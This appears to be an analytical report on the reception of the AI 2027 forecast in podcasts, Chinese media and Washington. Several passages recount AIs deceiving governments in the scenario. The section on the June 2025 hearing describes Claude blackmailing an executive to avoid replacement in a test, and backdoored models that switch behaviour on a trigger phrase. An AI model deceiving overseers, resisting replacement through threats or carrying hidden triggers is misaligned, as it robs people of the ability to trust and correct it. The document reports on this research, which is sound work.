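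Later Kokotajlo gave a better answer. He said that even if the robot economy took five years instead of one, the extra time would be of little use if the AIs spent it deceiving a government that thought all was well. By that argument, the plumber example Douthat dwelt on affects how soon people would be in danger, but not whether they would be.

Douthat and Kokotajlo spent about nine minutes on how AIs might come to deceive their makers and on the choice that splits the story. Kokotajlo compared an AI to a call-centre worker who seems to want to solve the customer's problem but may care more about whatever the pay depends on. Douthat compared the extinction ending to getting rid of a colony of rabbits that made it harder to grow carrots. Neither man mentioned biological weapons. Kokotajlo suggested that anyone who wanted to see what the ending looked like could read AI 2027.

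Douthat was more interested in the happier ending as a political problem. He thought the people who dealt directly with superintelligence would become "almost a priestly" caste, ruling with a few officials in Washington. Kokotajlo said it was worse, because power would go to whoever owned the AIs, whether or not they understood them. He hoped control of the AIs would work something like control of the American army, where commanding the troops does not give someone power over the country.

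Douthat also asked what the heads of AI companies hoped for. Kokotajlo hesitated, then said they were "definitely expecting the human race to be superseded". He mostly meant that AIs would run everything while people enjoyed the proceeds. Douthat suspected that some in the industry saw concern for human survival as a prejudice in favour of one's own species, and Kokotajlo agreed that some people did. The exchange is disturbing, and it concerns what living people believe, a subject AI 2027 says little about.

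In the last third of the interview, Douthat asked whether hallucination, the tendency of AI systems to make things up, might limit their progress. Kokotajlo said most hallucinations were honest mistakes, and that he used the word "lie" only where there was evidence that the AI knew better. Douthat then spent about seven minutes on consciousness. He argued that an AI that could reflect on itself seemed more likely to form a view of its "cosmic destiny" that left people out. Kokotajlo answered that if consciousness means the ability to notice one's own errors, companies will produce it anyway, because doing hard tasks well requires it. The forecast did not depend on whether the AI would also have real experiences.

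Douthat also suggested that intelligence might not give an AI much power. Being slightly better than an advertising agency at selling Coca-Cola, he argued, would not let an AI control a democracy. Kokotajlo agreed that each case needed its own estimate, and said the team had started from wartime precedents, such as when the United States converted car factories to make bombers.

Douthat then returned to the robot plumber, which he thought might never be much better than a human one. He said people might prefer the human anyway, just as he would still hire a human research assistant even if an AI were better in some ways. He expected such preferences to slow the spread of AI dramatically. Kokotajlo stood by his guess about the pace and argued that a slower robot economy would not help much.

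Douthat and Kokotajlo ended by discussing the purpose of humanity. Kokotajlo said he would teach his children wisdom and virtue, since the economy would no longer need their work. Douthat said he had "a religious answer" but would save it for another day. He signed off by promising to see Kokotajlo on the front lines of the Butlerian Jihad, the holy war against thinking machines in Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels, and Kokotajlo said he hoped he was "very wrong."

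Douthat supplied almost all the religious language. His guest, Kokotajlo, kept returning to training methods, incentives and uncertainty, and once interrupted to say that the scenario was a forecast and "not a recommendation". Douthat's audience heard nothing about the theft of Agent-2, the leak to the press or the committee's vote. They also didn't hear about Kokotajlo's record as a forecaster, so they had little basis for judging whether his forecasts were usually right.

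### Arguments about speed

Patel spent about 25 minutes on whether AI research could become self-accelerating, another 27 on whether superintelligence could transform science, and under 12 on misalignment. None of his 14 chapter titles refers to the deaths in AI 2027's race ending. He began the interview sceptical and told Kokotajlo and Alexander that he had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion three or four times while preparing.

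One of Patel's objections was that AI companies did not behave as if they were short of researchers. Friends at the laboratories had told him that perhaps 20 to 30 people made the main advances in pre-training, the stage when a model learns from huge amounts of text. He argued that if more researchers were so valuable, Google would move its best people from every department onto that team. He added that although Napoleon was said to be worth 40,000 soldiers, ten Napoleons would not have been worth 400,000.

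Kokotajlo agreed, and said the forecast already assumed that extra copies of a researcher soon stop helping. The gains would come from AIs that think faster than people and choose better experiments. In the scenario, their thinking speed rises from about 20 to 90 times human speed, after which extra speed hardly matters because judgement and computing power limit progress. This replies to the Napoleon objection and returns to the dispute that Greenblatt and the other critics could not settle, over how much good judgement can make up for a shortage of chips.

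Patel also asked why language models, which have absorbed most of what people have written online, had not made a discovery by connecting any of it. He gave the example of a person who found a migraine treatment after noticing that magnesium deficiency affects the brain in a similar way to a migraine. Alexander said people rarely make such connections either, and that hardly anyone notices that "happy", "hapless" and "perhaps" share a root until they read it in a dictionary. Kokotajlo said the reason was that nobody had trained the models to do it, and that such training would be very hard to set up. "Maybe that's why you should have longer timelines," Patel answered. Kokotajlo replied that in the scenario, AI coders first speed up work on such problems.

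On *Hard Fork*, Roose and Newton mostly raised other people's objections. Roose had shown the scenario to a prominent AI researcher who took it for an April Fool's joke. When Kokotajlo suggested that doubters read the literature, he was told that people listen to podcasts "specifically so they don't have to read the literature". His advice to critics was "write your own damn scenario". He said a believable one would either seem just as outlandish or assume that AI progress hits a wall.

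Roose also read an email from David Autor, an economist at MIT. Autor thought language models were a superpowered version of one part of human thought, and that strengthening that part would not supply the missing ones. "I just don't believe that swimming faster and faster allows you to fly," he wrote. Kokotajlo said he agreed, and that the scenario has several new kinds of AI between the superhuman coder and superintelligence. But Autor doubted whether anyone would find the missing parts soon, and the scenario answers that doubt by assuming that AI coders will help find them within months.

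The hosts then raised an argument by Saffron Huang, a researcher at Anthropic, that a vivid account of a race to superintelligence could help cause one. Kokotajlo said the team had worried about this from the first day. He recalled that Sam Altman had publicly credited Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI who is well known for warning of AI catastrophe, with speeding up AGI by drawing attention to it. Kokotajlo was gambling that enough people would react well to make up for those who reacted badly, and he preferred that to secret negotiations. His answer was candid, but he had no evidence about which reaction would be more common.

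Philip, who hosts the YouTube channel AI Explained, summarised AI 2027 without a guest and then criticised it, according to Kokotajlo and colleagues. He thought AI 2027 underestimated China and the gap between scoring well on tests and doing useful work. Lifland replied in the comments that the forecast had allowed for that gap, and Philip answered that it had missed part of the gap. He expected AI to beat people on every public test by 2027 or 2028, but said that some knowledge exists only inside specialist companies, which know its value and will ration it. He also objected to counting an AI as capable when it succeeds 80% of the time. An agent with that success rate completes five independent tasks in a row only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), which is far too unreliable for the autonomous cyberwarfare he had in mind.

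Nate Silver, a forecaster, and Maria Konnikova, a writer, host *Risky Business*, a podcast about decisions. In *Will AI Radically Change the World by 2027?*, they approached AI 2027 as poker players. They billed it as "pretty doom-y scenarios" and, according to Kokotajlo and colleagues, mostly summarised it. They disagreed most sharply over whether an AI could manipulate people. Silver said that good players learn not to let others manipulate them. Konnikova replied that this is easy at a poker table, where everyone knows the others are out to beat them, but much harder in ordinary life, where people need allies. Silver thought people could often spot a manipulator in ordinary life too, citing California's governor, Gavin Newsom, as someone obviously too slick.

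The authors answered that their overall forecast would hold even if AI turned out to be bad at manipulation. In the race ending, Agent-5 wins officials over largely by giving them good advice, which takes little charm. But the officials still have to believe that it is safe, so Silver's point is partly right.

### Who would be in charge

Beck hardly questioned the forecast. He said he had been talking about AI "forever" and found it both thrilling and frightening, and he asked whether people in the industry had seen *Jurassic Park* and *Ex Machina*. Kokotajlo said they had, and that fear of catastrophe was part of the founding story of DeepMind and OpenAI. Some founders, he said, had decided that if somebody was going to build superintelligence, it should be them.

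Beck mainly wanted to know whom to trust. He disliked OpenAI, preferred Elon Musk's X but did not fully trust Musk, and "certainly" did not trust the government. When he asked who would end up in control, Kokotajlo said it would probably be no one or, if anyone, "some CEO or president".

Kokotajlo then explained two kinds of safety research. Some researchers try to contain an AI that may be hostile by limiting what it can reach and having other copies of it keep watch. Others try to give it values that would make containment unnecessary. Beck compared containment to a baby gate, which a parent steps over, and said both approaches sounded as if they would fail.

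In the published transcript, neither Beck nor Kokotajlo described the theft of Agent-2, the race with China or the scenario's two endings. Kokotajlo gave the website's address and warned that his team would "probably get a bunch of things wrong". In another segment, on the same page of Beck's site, Beck said everyone agreed that America "must, must win" the AI race and urged President Trump to build nuclear power plants for it. Shortly before or after this, a guest told him that the race was reckless, and Beck seems to have understood the warning to be about who runs the companies.

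Blaze Media, Beck's own outlet, quoted Kokotajlo in *'Permanent dystopia'* (2025) on machines that could "literally kill everyone" and on why he left OpenAI. The article left out even his general remark that the future is hard to predict. It also did not name AI 2027 or tell readers that he had published a dated forecast they could check.

### What audiences heard about the date

Alexander subtitled his introduction to the scenario "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", and the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025) kept the subtitle. Other shows were less careful in their titles and summaries. In his summary, Patel promised a breakdown of "every month from now until the 2027 intelligence explosion", as though the date were certain. In the conversation itself, Alexander said that people who make such forecasts usually end up "totally humiliated".

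On *Hard Fork*, a host asked what was "very likely" to happen in the next couple of years, and Kokotajlo objected to the phrase. He put the chance of a fully autonomous superhuman coder by the end of 2027 at only 50%. He added that getting from that coder to superintelligence could take five years instead of one, or could take just two months.

| Host | Main subject | Host's main doubt | What listeners heard about the date |
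|---|---|---|---|
| Patel | Whether AI can speed up research | Extra researchers may not help much | The forecast could be badly wrong |
| Roose and Newton | Steps to superintelligence | Coding skill may not lead to general intelligence | 50% chance of a superhuman coder by end of 2027 |
| Beck | Who controls AI | Nobody can be trusted with it | The authors will get some things wrong |
| Douthat | Jobs, power and human purpose | Land, planning rules and human habits will slow it | "More like 2028" |
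| Rodriguez | Robots and longer timelines | Ordinary obstacles will slow it | Median of 2029, possibly decades later |

Rodriguez dealt with the date best. By then Kokotajlo's median was 2029, and she worried that listeners would think he had ruled out much later dates. He said he put 80–90% of his probability on the next ten years or so, and the rest on AI fizzling out for decades or for good. He also saw a 30–40% chance that current methods would stall within a few years. They spent 20 minutes on the case for longer timelines.

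### When the host agrees

Rodriguez pressed Kokotajlo harder about his forecast dates than anyone else did, although she works for 80,000 Hours, a career-advice group whose podcast "aims to help the world safely navigate the transition to transformative AI". That description comes from the notes to a later interview with Kokotajlo about his sequel, AI 2040 (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026).

Her position showed in other ways. The first half hour of the episode was the audio of a film about AI 2027. She told listeners that her colleagues had made it, and recommended it as "just really, really great". Near the end she said that her beliefs had "lots in common" with his, but that on most days she found them too upsetting to keep in mind. She closed by thanking him for his sacrifices.

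She also raised Douthat's objection about robots, and kept returning to it for most of 19 minutes. Companies could turn car factories over to robots, she said, but lobbyists, regulations and people's slowness to adopt new things usually get in the way. When she asked how much these would slow things down, Kokotajlo said, "Enormously. That's why it takes a whole year in AI 2027."

He started with the Second World War, when American factories switched from making cars to making bombers within a couple of years. All the usual obstacles existed then, so the wartime figure already includes them. To estimate how much faster a superintelligence could go, he reasoned that if Musk builds factories twice as fast as other leading industrialists, a superintelligence should be at least twice as fast as Musk. He guessed about five times faster overall, and admitted that he had no data.

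Rodriguez asked whether governments would really treat the race as a war. He said that the superintelligences would understand that it was a war and tell governments so. That answer is weak, because in the race ending those same AIs are lying to the government for their own benefit, but Rodriguez did not press him on this. She had introduced the question as a matter of "really convincing my gut", and with most of her doubts she similarly wanted help believing a conclusion she already found persuasive. Unlike Roose, who had raised Autor's case, she did not put any named critic's case to him.

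Because she and Kokotajlo agreed, she also had time to ask what anyone should do, a question that Douthat and Beck barely touched. Kokotajlo said that the slowdown ending was "not a safe plan" and showed humanity getting lucky, although a significant group of people at the AI companies were aiming for something like it. He wanted companies to tell the public what their most advanced systems could do, and governments to reach a verifiable agreement. In most of his team's war games, the players representing America and China wanted a deal but did not trust each other to keep it. He therefore called for more research into devices that track AI chips and show how they are used.

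Other hosts with a stake in the subject were less careful. The Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns against harmful technology design, also had Kokotajlo on its podcast. In their notes for the episode, *Daniel Kokotajlo Forecasts the End of Human Dominance*, Harris, Barcay and Raskin put his resignation in 2023, a year too early. They also wrote that humans lose control in the scenario "within just the next few years", without giving a range of dates.

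The independent hosts also had connections to AI 2027 or to AI companies. Silver's listeners learned that he had commented on a draft of AI 2027. Douthat disclosed that his newspaper was suing OpenAI. Patel's sponsors included Scale, which sells training data to AI laboratories, and WorkOS, whose customers include OpenAI and Anthropic. None of these connections visibly softened the hosts' questions. Patel recommended AI 2027 to his audience, as Rodriguez did, but he first spent most of an hour trying to refute its central claim.

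## How Chinese-language media retold AI 2027

Chinese writers began summarising AI 2027 less than a day after it came out. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*, a study that appeared on LessWrong in spring 2025, is the fullest record of what they wrote. The study reports that many of the retellings left out China, even though the race with China drives most of the plot.

The researchers searched Chinese news outlets, video platforms, forums, microblogs and personal blogs, and used an AI research tool to look for more. They concentrated on 4 to 7 April 2025 and analysed nine items: a news article, a forum discussion, two videos and five blog-style posts. Larsen and Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, gave the researchers comments.

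| Item | Known audience | Treatment of China |
|---|---|---|
| Article on WeChat, Sina Finance and The Paper | Unknown | Left out |
| Discussion on Zhihu | 155,480 views | Debated openly |
| Walkthrough on Bilibili | 105 views | Mostly kept |
| Excerpt from Patel's interview on Bilibili | 844 views | Stops before the part on China |
| Post on Weibo | Unknown | Brief mention of the race |
| Liu Wei's blog | Unknown | Covered in detail |
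| Post on Juejin | 24 views | Covered, including Taiwan |
| Post on Tencent News | One like, one comment | One joke |
| Post on the blog Yumiok | Unknown | Left out |

AI 2027 had by far its largest known Chinese-language audience on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site similar to Quora. The two videos on Bilibili, a Chinese counterpart to YouTube, had fewer than a thousand views between them. The only full Chinese translation found, credited to Google's Gemini 2.5 model, had 105 views.

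Two of the nine items omit China, and five at least mention the race. "Many" is a fair description of the omissions, but the authors overstate the case by writing that Chinese-language reporting "surgically excised" the sensitive parts. Several items say AI 2027 is 76 pages long when it has 71, so some writers probably copied from others. Yumiok repeated that mistake and may have copied the omission of China from the same source.

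The excerpt from Patel's interview is weak evidence of censorship. It runs for 46 minutes, has Chinese subtitles and ends before the sections on China and misalignment. The study suggests an editorial preference, and reports that the account had not uploaded the rest separately. But the excerpt also lacks the section on whether superintelligence can transform science, which is not an especially sensitive subject. Whoever subtitled the three-hour interview may have stopped after the first quarter.

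### A timeline without China

The clearest case is the news article that the technology outlet Xinzhiyuan (新智元, "New Intelligence Era") published on 4 April. Its headline said that superintelligence would take over the world in 2027 and turn humans into NPCs, the background characters in video games. The article appeared first on WeChat, then on Sina Finance, a large financial site, and finally on The Paper, a news site that is livelier than traditional state media but still regulated by the state.

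Xinzhiyuan opened with a condensed timeline, which the study translates in full. Part of the translation appears below, beside Kokotajlo and colleagues' headings.

| Date | Heading in AI 2027 | Xinzhiyuan's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Coding Automation | Programming becomes automated |
| Mid 2026 | China Wakes Up | None |
| Late 2026 | AI Takes Some Jobs | AI replaces some jobs |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 Never Finishes Learning | None |
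| February 2027 | China Steals Agent-2 | None |
| March 2027 | Algorithmic Breakthroughs | Algorithmic breakthrough, Agent-2 is born |
| August 2027 | The Geopolitics of Superintelligence | None |
| September 2027 | Agent-4, the Superhuman AI Researcher | Agent-4 surpasses human AI researchers |

In AI 2027, OpenBrain is already training Agent-2 in January, China steals it in February, and breakthroughs in March produce Agent-3. Xinzhiyuan's retelling omits the theft, says Agent-2 was created in March, and drops Agent-3 from the timeline. The wrong date and the missing Agent-3 look more like carelessness than politics.

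Somebody probably removed the race between the two countries from Xinzhiyuan's version on purpose, although shortening the story could explain some of the missing entries. AI 2027 has 14 dated headings up to September 2027, three of them about China or geopolitics, and Xinzhiyuan kept seven of the 14 periods. A writer who chose seven at random would lose all three about one time in ten (7/14 × 6/13 × 5/12 ≈ 0.10). But writers summarising a thriller usually keep its most dramatic events, and the theft is one of them. Xinzhiyuan also explained the timeline at length and, according to the study, still left out the race.

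The cut makes AI 2027 less political but also harder to understand. Without a Chinese rival two months behind, it is unclear why OpenBrain would keep using an AI that its own safety team distrusts, or why the authors think an agreement between governments might help.

Xinzhiyuan did include critics. It ended with Farhadi's criticism and Kokotajlo's 70% estimate, both of which had appeared in Roose's *New York Times* article.

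### Writers who kept the plot

Liu Wei, who writes a blog called "Let's make AGI Real", covered the theft of Agent-2, the merging of Chinese research efforts, and the secret deal in which a Chinese AI betrays its makers. He called China "East Big" (东大), a light disguise that human readers would easily recognize. He also argued that AI 2027 had overlooked shortages of energy and data, and compared its dates with more conservative forecasts. But he followed the story only as far as October 2027 on the race branch and never mentioned the slowdown ending, so his version was much gloomier than the original. His blog runs on WordPress, which is difficult to use from mainland China, and the study raised the possibility that he lived elsewhere.

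The most faithful summary was an anonymous post on Juejin titled "AI 2027: A Science Fiction Article". It described the race, the stolen model, Taiwan and both endings. The study suggests that the science fiction label let the writer cover all this without repercussions. That may be right, but the post had only 24 views two weeks later, so it would probably have escaped notice without the label.

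The Bilibili walkthrough compared AI 2027 to Philip K. Dick's stories. It conveyed most of the early Chinese scenes accurately but skipped the protests against China's government in the slowdown ending. On Weibo, an account affiliated with Peking University insisted that AI 2027 was not science fiction, and mentioned only briefly that rivalry with America makes slowing down difficult. Liu Pangpang, on Tencent News, found the scenario scaremongering but worth reading. He kept the entry in which China wakes up to AI in mid-2026, and asked whether this hadn't already happened ahead of schedule.

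### Objections on Zhihu

More than 36 people answered a Zhihu question about what to make of AI 2027. Some raised the same doubts as American critics, questioning its assumptions about how hard it is to align an AI or expecting political upheaval to disrupt its timeline. One took the scenario more seriously because of Kokotajlo's record as a forecaster. Others dismissed it as "semi-science fiction" that might be meant to influence American policy.

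Many people objected that AI 2027 was anti-Chinese. One pointed out that a large share of OpenAI's staff were Chinese immigrants and asked, "why do former OpenAI people hate China?" A reader who commented on the study thought the main problem was that China has to steal its best model in the story. After the success of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and of Chinese electric cars, the reader argued, this sounds to Chinese readers like more "China bad" noise, and they stop reading before they reach the warning about AI.

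The complaint is partly fair. China's AI effort in the story depends on theft, smuggled chips and spies, whereas OpenBrain gets ahead by doing research. But AI 2027 doesn't make America look peaceful. The President responds to the theft with cyberattacks on DeepCent, and the Pentagon draws up plans to attack Chinese datacentres. In August 2027, China sounds out American diplomats about arms control but gets nowhere. Xinzhiyuan told its readers none of this. In Washington, some politicians took the scenario as a warning about China.

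### Censorship as a signal

The study proposed using censorship to gauge how seriously Beijing takes advanced AI. It predicted that if China's leaders came to see AGI as a matter of national security, censors would block foreign forecasts more consistently, especially those showing China in a race. Chinese discussion of AGI would also become more uniform, and officials would start promoting an approved account of the country's AI ambitions. In April 2025 the AI 2027 website was still accessible in China without special software, even though it describes a coup and a democratic revolution there. The study took this as a possible sign that AGI was not yet a priority.

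The idea is ingenious, but the evidence is hard to interpret because a nervous writer, a cautious editor, a publisher's house rules and a state order would all produce the same omissions. The authors acknowledge this, and think self-censorship is the most likely explanation for most of the posts. If the WeChat version of Xinzhiyuan's article already left out China, the cut was made before Sina Finance or The Paper received the article. That would suggest Xinzhiyuan made the cut itself, but wouldn't show whether anyone had told it to.

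A more basic problem is that the China storyline in AI 2027 would be risky to summarise even if Beijing had no interest in AGI. A novel about stolen fighter jets and a coup in Beijing would make editors just as nervous. Cutting such material shows what people think the state doesn't want published about it, which may have little to do with AI.

It is also hard to infer much from the website being accessible in China. Readers of the study pointed out that China's firewall works from a blacklist, that even popular new sites can take months to be added, and that the censors may never have noticed this one. Another reader suggested that China's leaders might be discussing AI strategy seriously but keeping it off the public internet. The study itself suggested that censors concentrate on material that could mobilise large numbers of people, which AI 2027 was not doing. Yet the item with the highest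 known view count, a Zhihu thread, was also one of the frankest. Zhihu locked it on 7 April, but said it did so because the thread had become a trending post.

The study also has no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the Chinese pattern is unusual. One reader asked for the same analysis of Western coverage. Some of the same details were missing from coverage that wasn't subject to Beijing's censors. Beck's and Douthat's American audiences didn't hear about the theft of Agent-2, and a column in *Business Weekly*, a Taiwanese magazine, left out both the theft and the scenario's discussion of invading Taiwan, judging by the English version that its author posted under the study. The study's nine items, from four days, show that some writers removed China from the story, but not how common this was or whether it lasted.

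### Warnings in 2026

Xinzhiyuan returned to the subject in November 2026, when the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), or "Former OpenAI researcher changes his tune", again did not mention China, though China was less relevant to an article about dates. It was much more careful than the 2025 article. It gave the results of three forecasting methods, which ranged from February 2027 to mid-2028, and warned that one of the key numbers was a guess and that most of the evidence for it was secret.

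Chinese outlets had covered a more dramatic warning that September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. On the business site Huxiu, Yin (2026), in *Anthropic研究员因担心AGI失控而辞职*, took Coxon's fears seriously and kept the point that new Chinese competitors made it harder for American companies to avoid compromising on safety. This doesn't show that AI 2027's plot had become safe to repeat, because the plot portrays China as a thief, which is less flattering than a competitor.

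Other writers were more suspicious of the warnings. iFanr's *Anthropic研究员辞职刷屏，4天7位AI大牛警告，AI或灭绝人类？* (2026) listed seven insiders who had spoken out within four days, then cited an academic argument that talk of extinction serves a few technology companies and draws attention away from existing harms. It contrasted this argument with a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, 38% of whom gave extremely bad outcomes such as extinction at least a 10% chance. Huxiu's *谁在给我们制造AI焦虑* (2026), or "Who is manufacturing our AI anxiety?", argued that money was shaping both frightening and cheerful stories about AI. It objected that an Anthropic researcher's estimate of a more than 10% risk of catastrophe had spread widely, while his remark that current models were fairly safe had not.

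Fang Zhouzi, a science writer who publishes in Chinese on Substack, thought people who expected extinction had consumed too much science fiction, but he took the danger of losing control of AI seriously. In Fang (2026), *人工智能的危险究竟会有多大？*, he repeated a joke from the head of the AI company Hugging Face, who compared AI developers warning about AI to an air-conditioner salesman talking about global warming.

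IT Home's *多名研究人员称“AI末日论”存在夸大成分* (2026) relayed the views of sceptical researchers, as reported by the American outlet Business Insider. The researchers argued that an AI can design a virus on a computer, but somebody still has to assemble it in a laboratory and test whether it spreads and evades the immune system. This is a good reason to doubt that today's AI could carry out AI 2027's biological attack alone, but a weaker objection to the scenario itself, in which the AI has years to build factories and robots before it attacks.

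State and party media also covered the subject. *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, published Peng and Zeng (2026), *为何全球关注超级人工智能*, a dialogue between one of its commentators and the AI safety researcher Zeng Yi on why the world was paying attention to superintelligence. In July, Guancha's *AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026) reported Zeng telling a forum in Beijing that the risk of AI causing human extinction had always existed, and that people must not forget their responsibility to control it. Such articles show that editors could print warnings of extinction. They are poor evidence of the official messaging about China's ambitions that the study had proposed watching for, because Zeng runs an AI safety institute and was urging caution.

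The *Global Times*, a party-owned tabloid, took a different line in September, when it ran Chen (2026) under the headline *AI“末日论”被联合国专家驳斥* ("UN experts refute AI 'doomsday' talk"). The experts' comments were milder than the headline. One of them, a Google DeepMind executive, said stoking fear was not very helpful. Maria Ressa, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, criticised both people who dismiss the risk and those who expect killer robots. Her co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, asked only that people separate what scientists know from what they infer, and said experts still disagree about the inferences. Chen did not mention that Bengio had signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause.

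## What politicians took from AI 2027

JD Vance, the American vice president, is the most senior politician to say he has read AI 2027. He mentioned it once, in passing, when Douthat interviewed him in May 2025. "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on," Vance said, adding that he hadn't listened to the podcast. Douthat replied that anyone who had read the paper had the gist, and went on to his next question.

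Vance didn't give the paper's title or name an author, but there is little doubt he meant AI 2027, because Kokotajlo had been Douthat's guest that month. Douthat didn't ask Vance whether he believed the paper or how he had come across it. Vance's one sentence about it is therefore the only evidence that AI 2027 reached the White House, and any effect it had there can only be inferred from the remarks around that sentence.

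Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, quoted those remarks at length in *AI #117*. Before bringing up the paper, Vance had predicted "a relatively slow pace of change". He recalled forecasts from the 1970s that cash machines would put bank tellers out of work, and said there are more tellers today than there were then. He thought truck drivers would sleep more and earn more while AI handled the long stretches of highway. Mowshowitz called this a zombie argument. He argued that people who lose one job to AI can move to another only until AI can do that one too, and he didn't see why anyone would employ as many drivers for trucks that drive themselves.

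Vance worried more about teenagers finding chatbots easier company than each other, a world with no cybersecurity, and AI interfering with communications from space. AI 2027 includes cyberattacks, but its main danger is an AI with its own goals, which Vance didn't mention until Douthat raised it. Vance still expected change to be slow, although he had read AI 2027, in which AI overtakes human researchers within months.

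Douthat asked Vance whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know. He feared that if America paused and China didn't, Americans might find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." He then said that the American government was not equipped to give full moral leadership on AI, and that he hoped Pope Leo would provide it.

Mowshowitz was pleasantly surprised by Vance's answer and treated it as an "opening bid" from someone who would pause if it were necessary and China did the same. SE Gyges took it as a sign that AI 2027 encourages a race. Both interpretations go well beyond what Vance said. He asked whether China would pause but did not offer to pause alongside it, and he did not say that AI 2027 had made him worry about China. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, American fears of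 losing an AI race date from 2017, when China published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030, so Vance did not need AI 2027 to learn about them.

Vance's objection to a pause, that AI could enslave Americans on China's behalf, also assumes that the AI would obey China. AI 2027 disputes this. In its race ending, China's AI deceives the Chinese government just as America's AI deceives the American one, and everyone loses. If that happened, a Chinese lead would be dangerous but wouldn't amount to a Chinese victory, so falling behind would be a weaker reason to keep going. Vance may have considered this and rejected it, but he didn't say so.

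### Vance before and since

Vance had made his views on AI clear before AI 2027 came out. In a speech in Paris in February 2025, which Roll Call (2025) transcribed, he complained that conferences on new technology were often "too self-conscious, too risk averse", and said that AI called for the opposite. The same year, at Les Invalides in Paris, he compared AI to the sword of the Marquis de Lafayette, a French hero of the American Revolution, saying that both were dangerous in the wrong hands but tools for liberty in the right ones. The comparison leaves out misalignment, because a sword is fully under its owner's control.

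The tone of Vance's later remarks varies much more than their substance. In May 2026 he told NBC News that what he had read of Pope Leo's encyclical on AI, which warned of "new forms of slavery", sounded "very profound" (*Vance hails Pope Leo's AI encyclical as 'profound'*). The next month, The Atlantic's *J. D. Vance's AI Doctrine* (2026) found it unclear how his thinking might translate into policy. Nathaniel Persily, who co-directs Stanford Law School's AI initiative, told the magazine he wasn't surprised that the administration had no plan for AI's effects on jobs, because no country seemed to have a thought-out one.

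That September, the Christian podcaster Bryce Crawford asked Vance about the end times. Vance replied that there was "spiritual dark energy" around some uses of AI. Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026) contrasted this remark with his administration's support for deregulation and new data centres.

Two weeks later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI warned that people could lose control of the future to AI. Vance answered that Americans shouldn't be "scared of anything". He found it odd that so many AI companies were begging the government to regulate them, and said it felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse" (Sunil, 2026, *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*). President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, which the country already had. He called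 the recent concerns a "hoax" and a "SICK conspiracy" (Global News, 2026).

Suspicion of the companies' motives is reasonable, but it does not answer critics who have left them, such as Kokotajlo. Within days Vance was also warning of "Frankenstein", according to the headline of CBN News' *AI Tells Future Self to Break Free from Humans* (2026). In *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028*, Galbraith (2026) dismissed Vance's half-sceptical manner as an act and called it a model for Republicans who want to move beyond Trumpism.

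Vance came closest to rejecting AI 2027's conclusion at the end of September, after a White House meeting with technology executives. IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance* (2026) quoted him complaining of "doomerism" and saying, without giving a reason, that a takeover by killer robots was "just not gonna happen". The takeover he described differed from the one in AI 2027, where Agent-5 first wins officials over. He thought the real risks came from careless developers and from hackers with powerful models. He wanted to rely first on competition and existing product liability law, and to add rules later if those failed.

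Vance also said the administration was now calling AI "super intelligence". Used this way, the term includes the chatbots people already have, which makes it harder to discuss the far more capable systems that AI 2027 warns about.

Vance's tone changed most on the economy. In a speech at Samford University in Alabama around 1 December 2026, listed in Semblen's *Vance speaks at Samford University in Alabama*, he talked about AI and wealth inequality. The Russian state news agency RIA Novosti reported that he warned AI could turn Americans into "wage slaves", a much darker picture than his earlier example of well-rested truck drivers. But the phrase is closer to the Pope's "new forms of slavery" than to anything in AI 2027, and Vance had praised the encyclical far more warmly than he ever spoke of the scenario. His position on whether to slow AI down was roughly the same as it had been in Paris.

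### The hearing of June 2025

On 25 June, twelve weeks after AI 2027 came out, the U.S. House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on AI and China. *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025) is the official transcript. Its subtitle, "Why U.S. AI Must Lead", gives the chairman's view, but several members asked about losing control of AI. People who follow AI policy took the hearing as a sign that ideas like those in the scenario had reached Congress.

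Nobody at the hearing mentioned AI 2027 or Kokotajlo.

Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix* in which the last humans fight an army of machines. He described the machines as a form of artificial general intelligence (AGI), then said China was making an all-out push to dominate the technology. He also displayed a press report that OpenAI's chief scientist had wanted to build a bunker before releasing AGI. Whether an AI was American or Chinese, Krishnamoorthi said, "it should not be released until we know it is safe". He was working on the AGI Safety Act, a bill that would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to obey the laws that apply to people.

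Neal Dunn, a Republican from Florida, had been reading a newsletter by one of the witnesses, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. It described an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude, working as an assistant at a fictional company, read emails saying that an executive planned to replace it and implying that the executive was having an affair. In some runs, Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive dropped the plan. Dunn asked whether he should be worried. Clark said no, because American companies do this research and publish it, whereas nobody would hear about the same behaviour in a Chinese model.

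Dunn then asked whether a Chinese AI could behave well for six months and then change. Clark said Anthropic's research had shown something similar, that developers can train a model to seem fine until a certain word or phrase triggers different behavior. He said checking one model for this would take an Anthropic team about a month, and Dunn replied that he was "not sure" he felt "a lot better."

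Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, asked the question closest to AI 2027's plot. She asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their AI systems, and whether that would endanger everyone even if the United States kept control of its own. She also asked whether a loss of control by any country, including the United States, could produce an independent AI that the whole world would have to deal with. Vance's answer to Douthat did not address this possibility. Tokuda had used most of her five minutes on budget cuts and electricity, so she asked for written replies, and no witness answered her aloud.

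Tokuda credited her concern about superintelligence to another witness, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. Beall had worked on AI at the Pentagon and co-founded Gladstone AI, which works on the security of advanced models. He told the committee that America was in two races. One was a traditional great-power contest with China for economic and military advantage. The other was the race to superintelligence, which he described as "humanity against time" because people might lose control of what they built.

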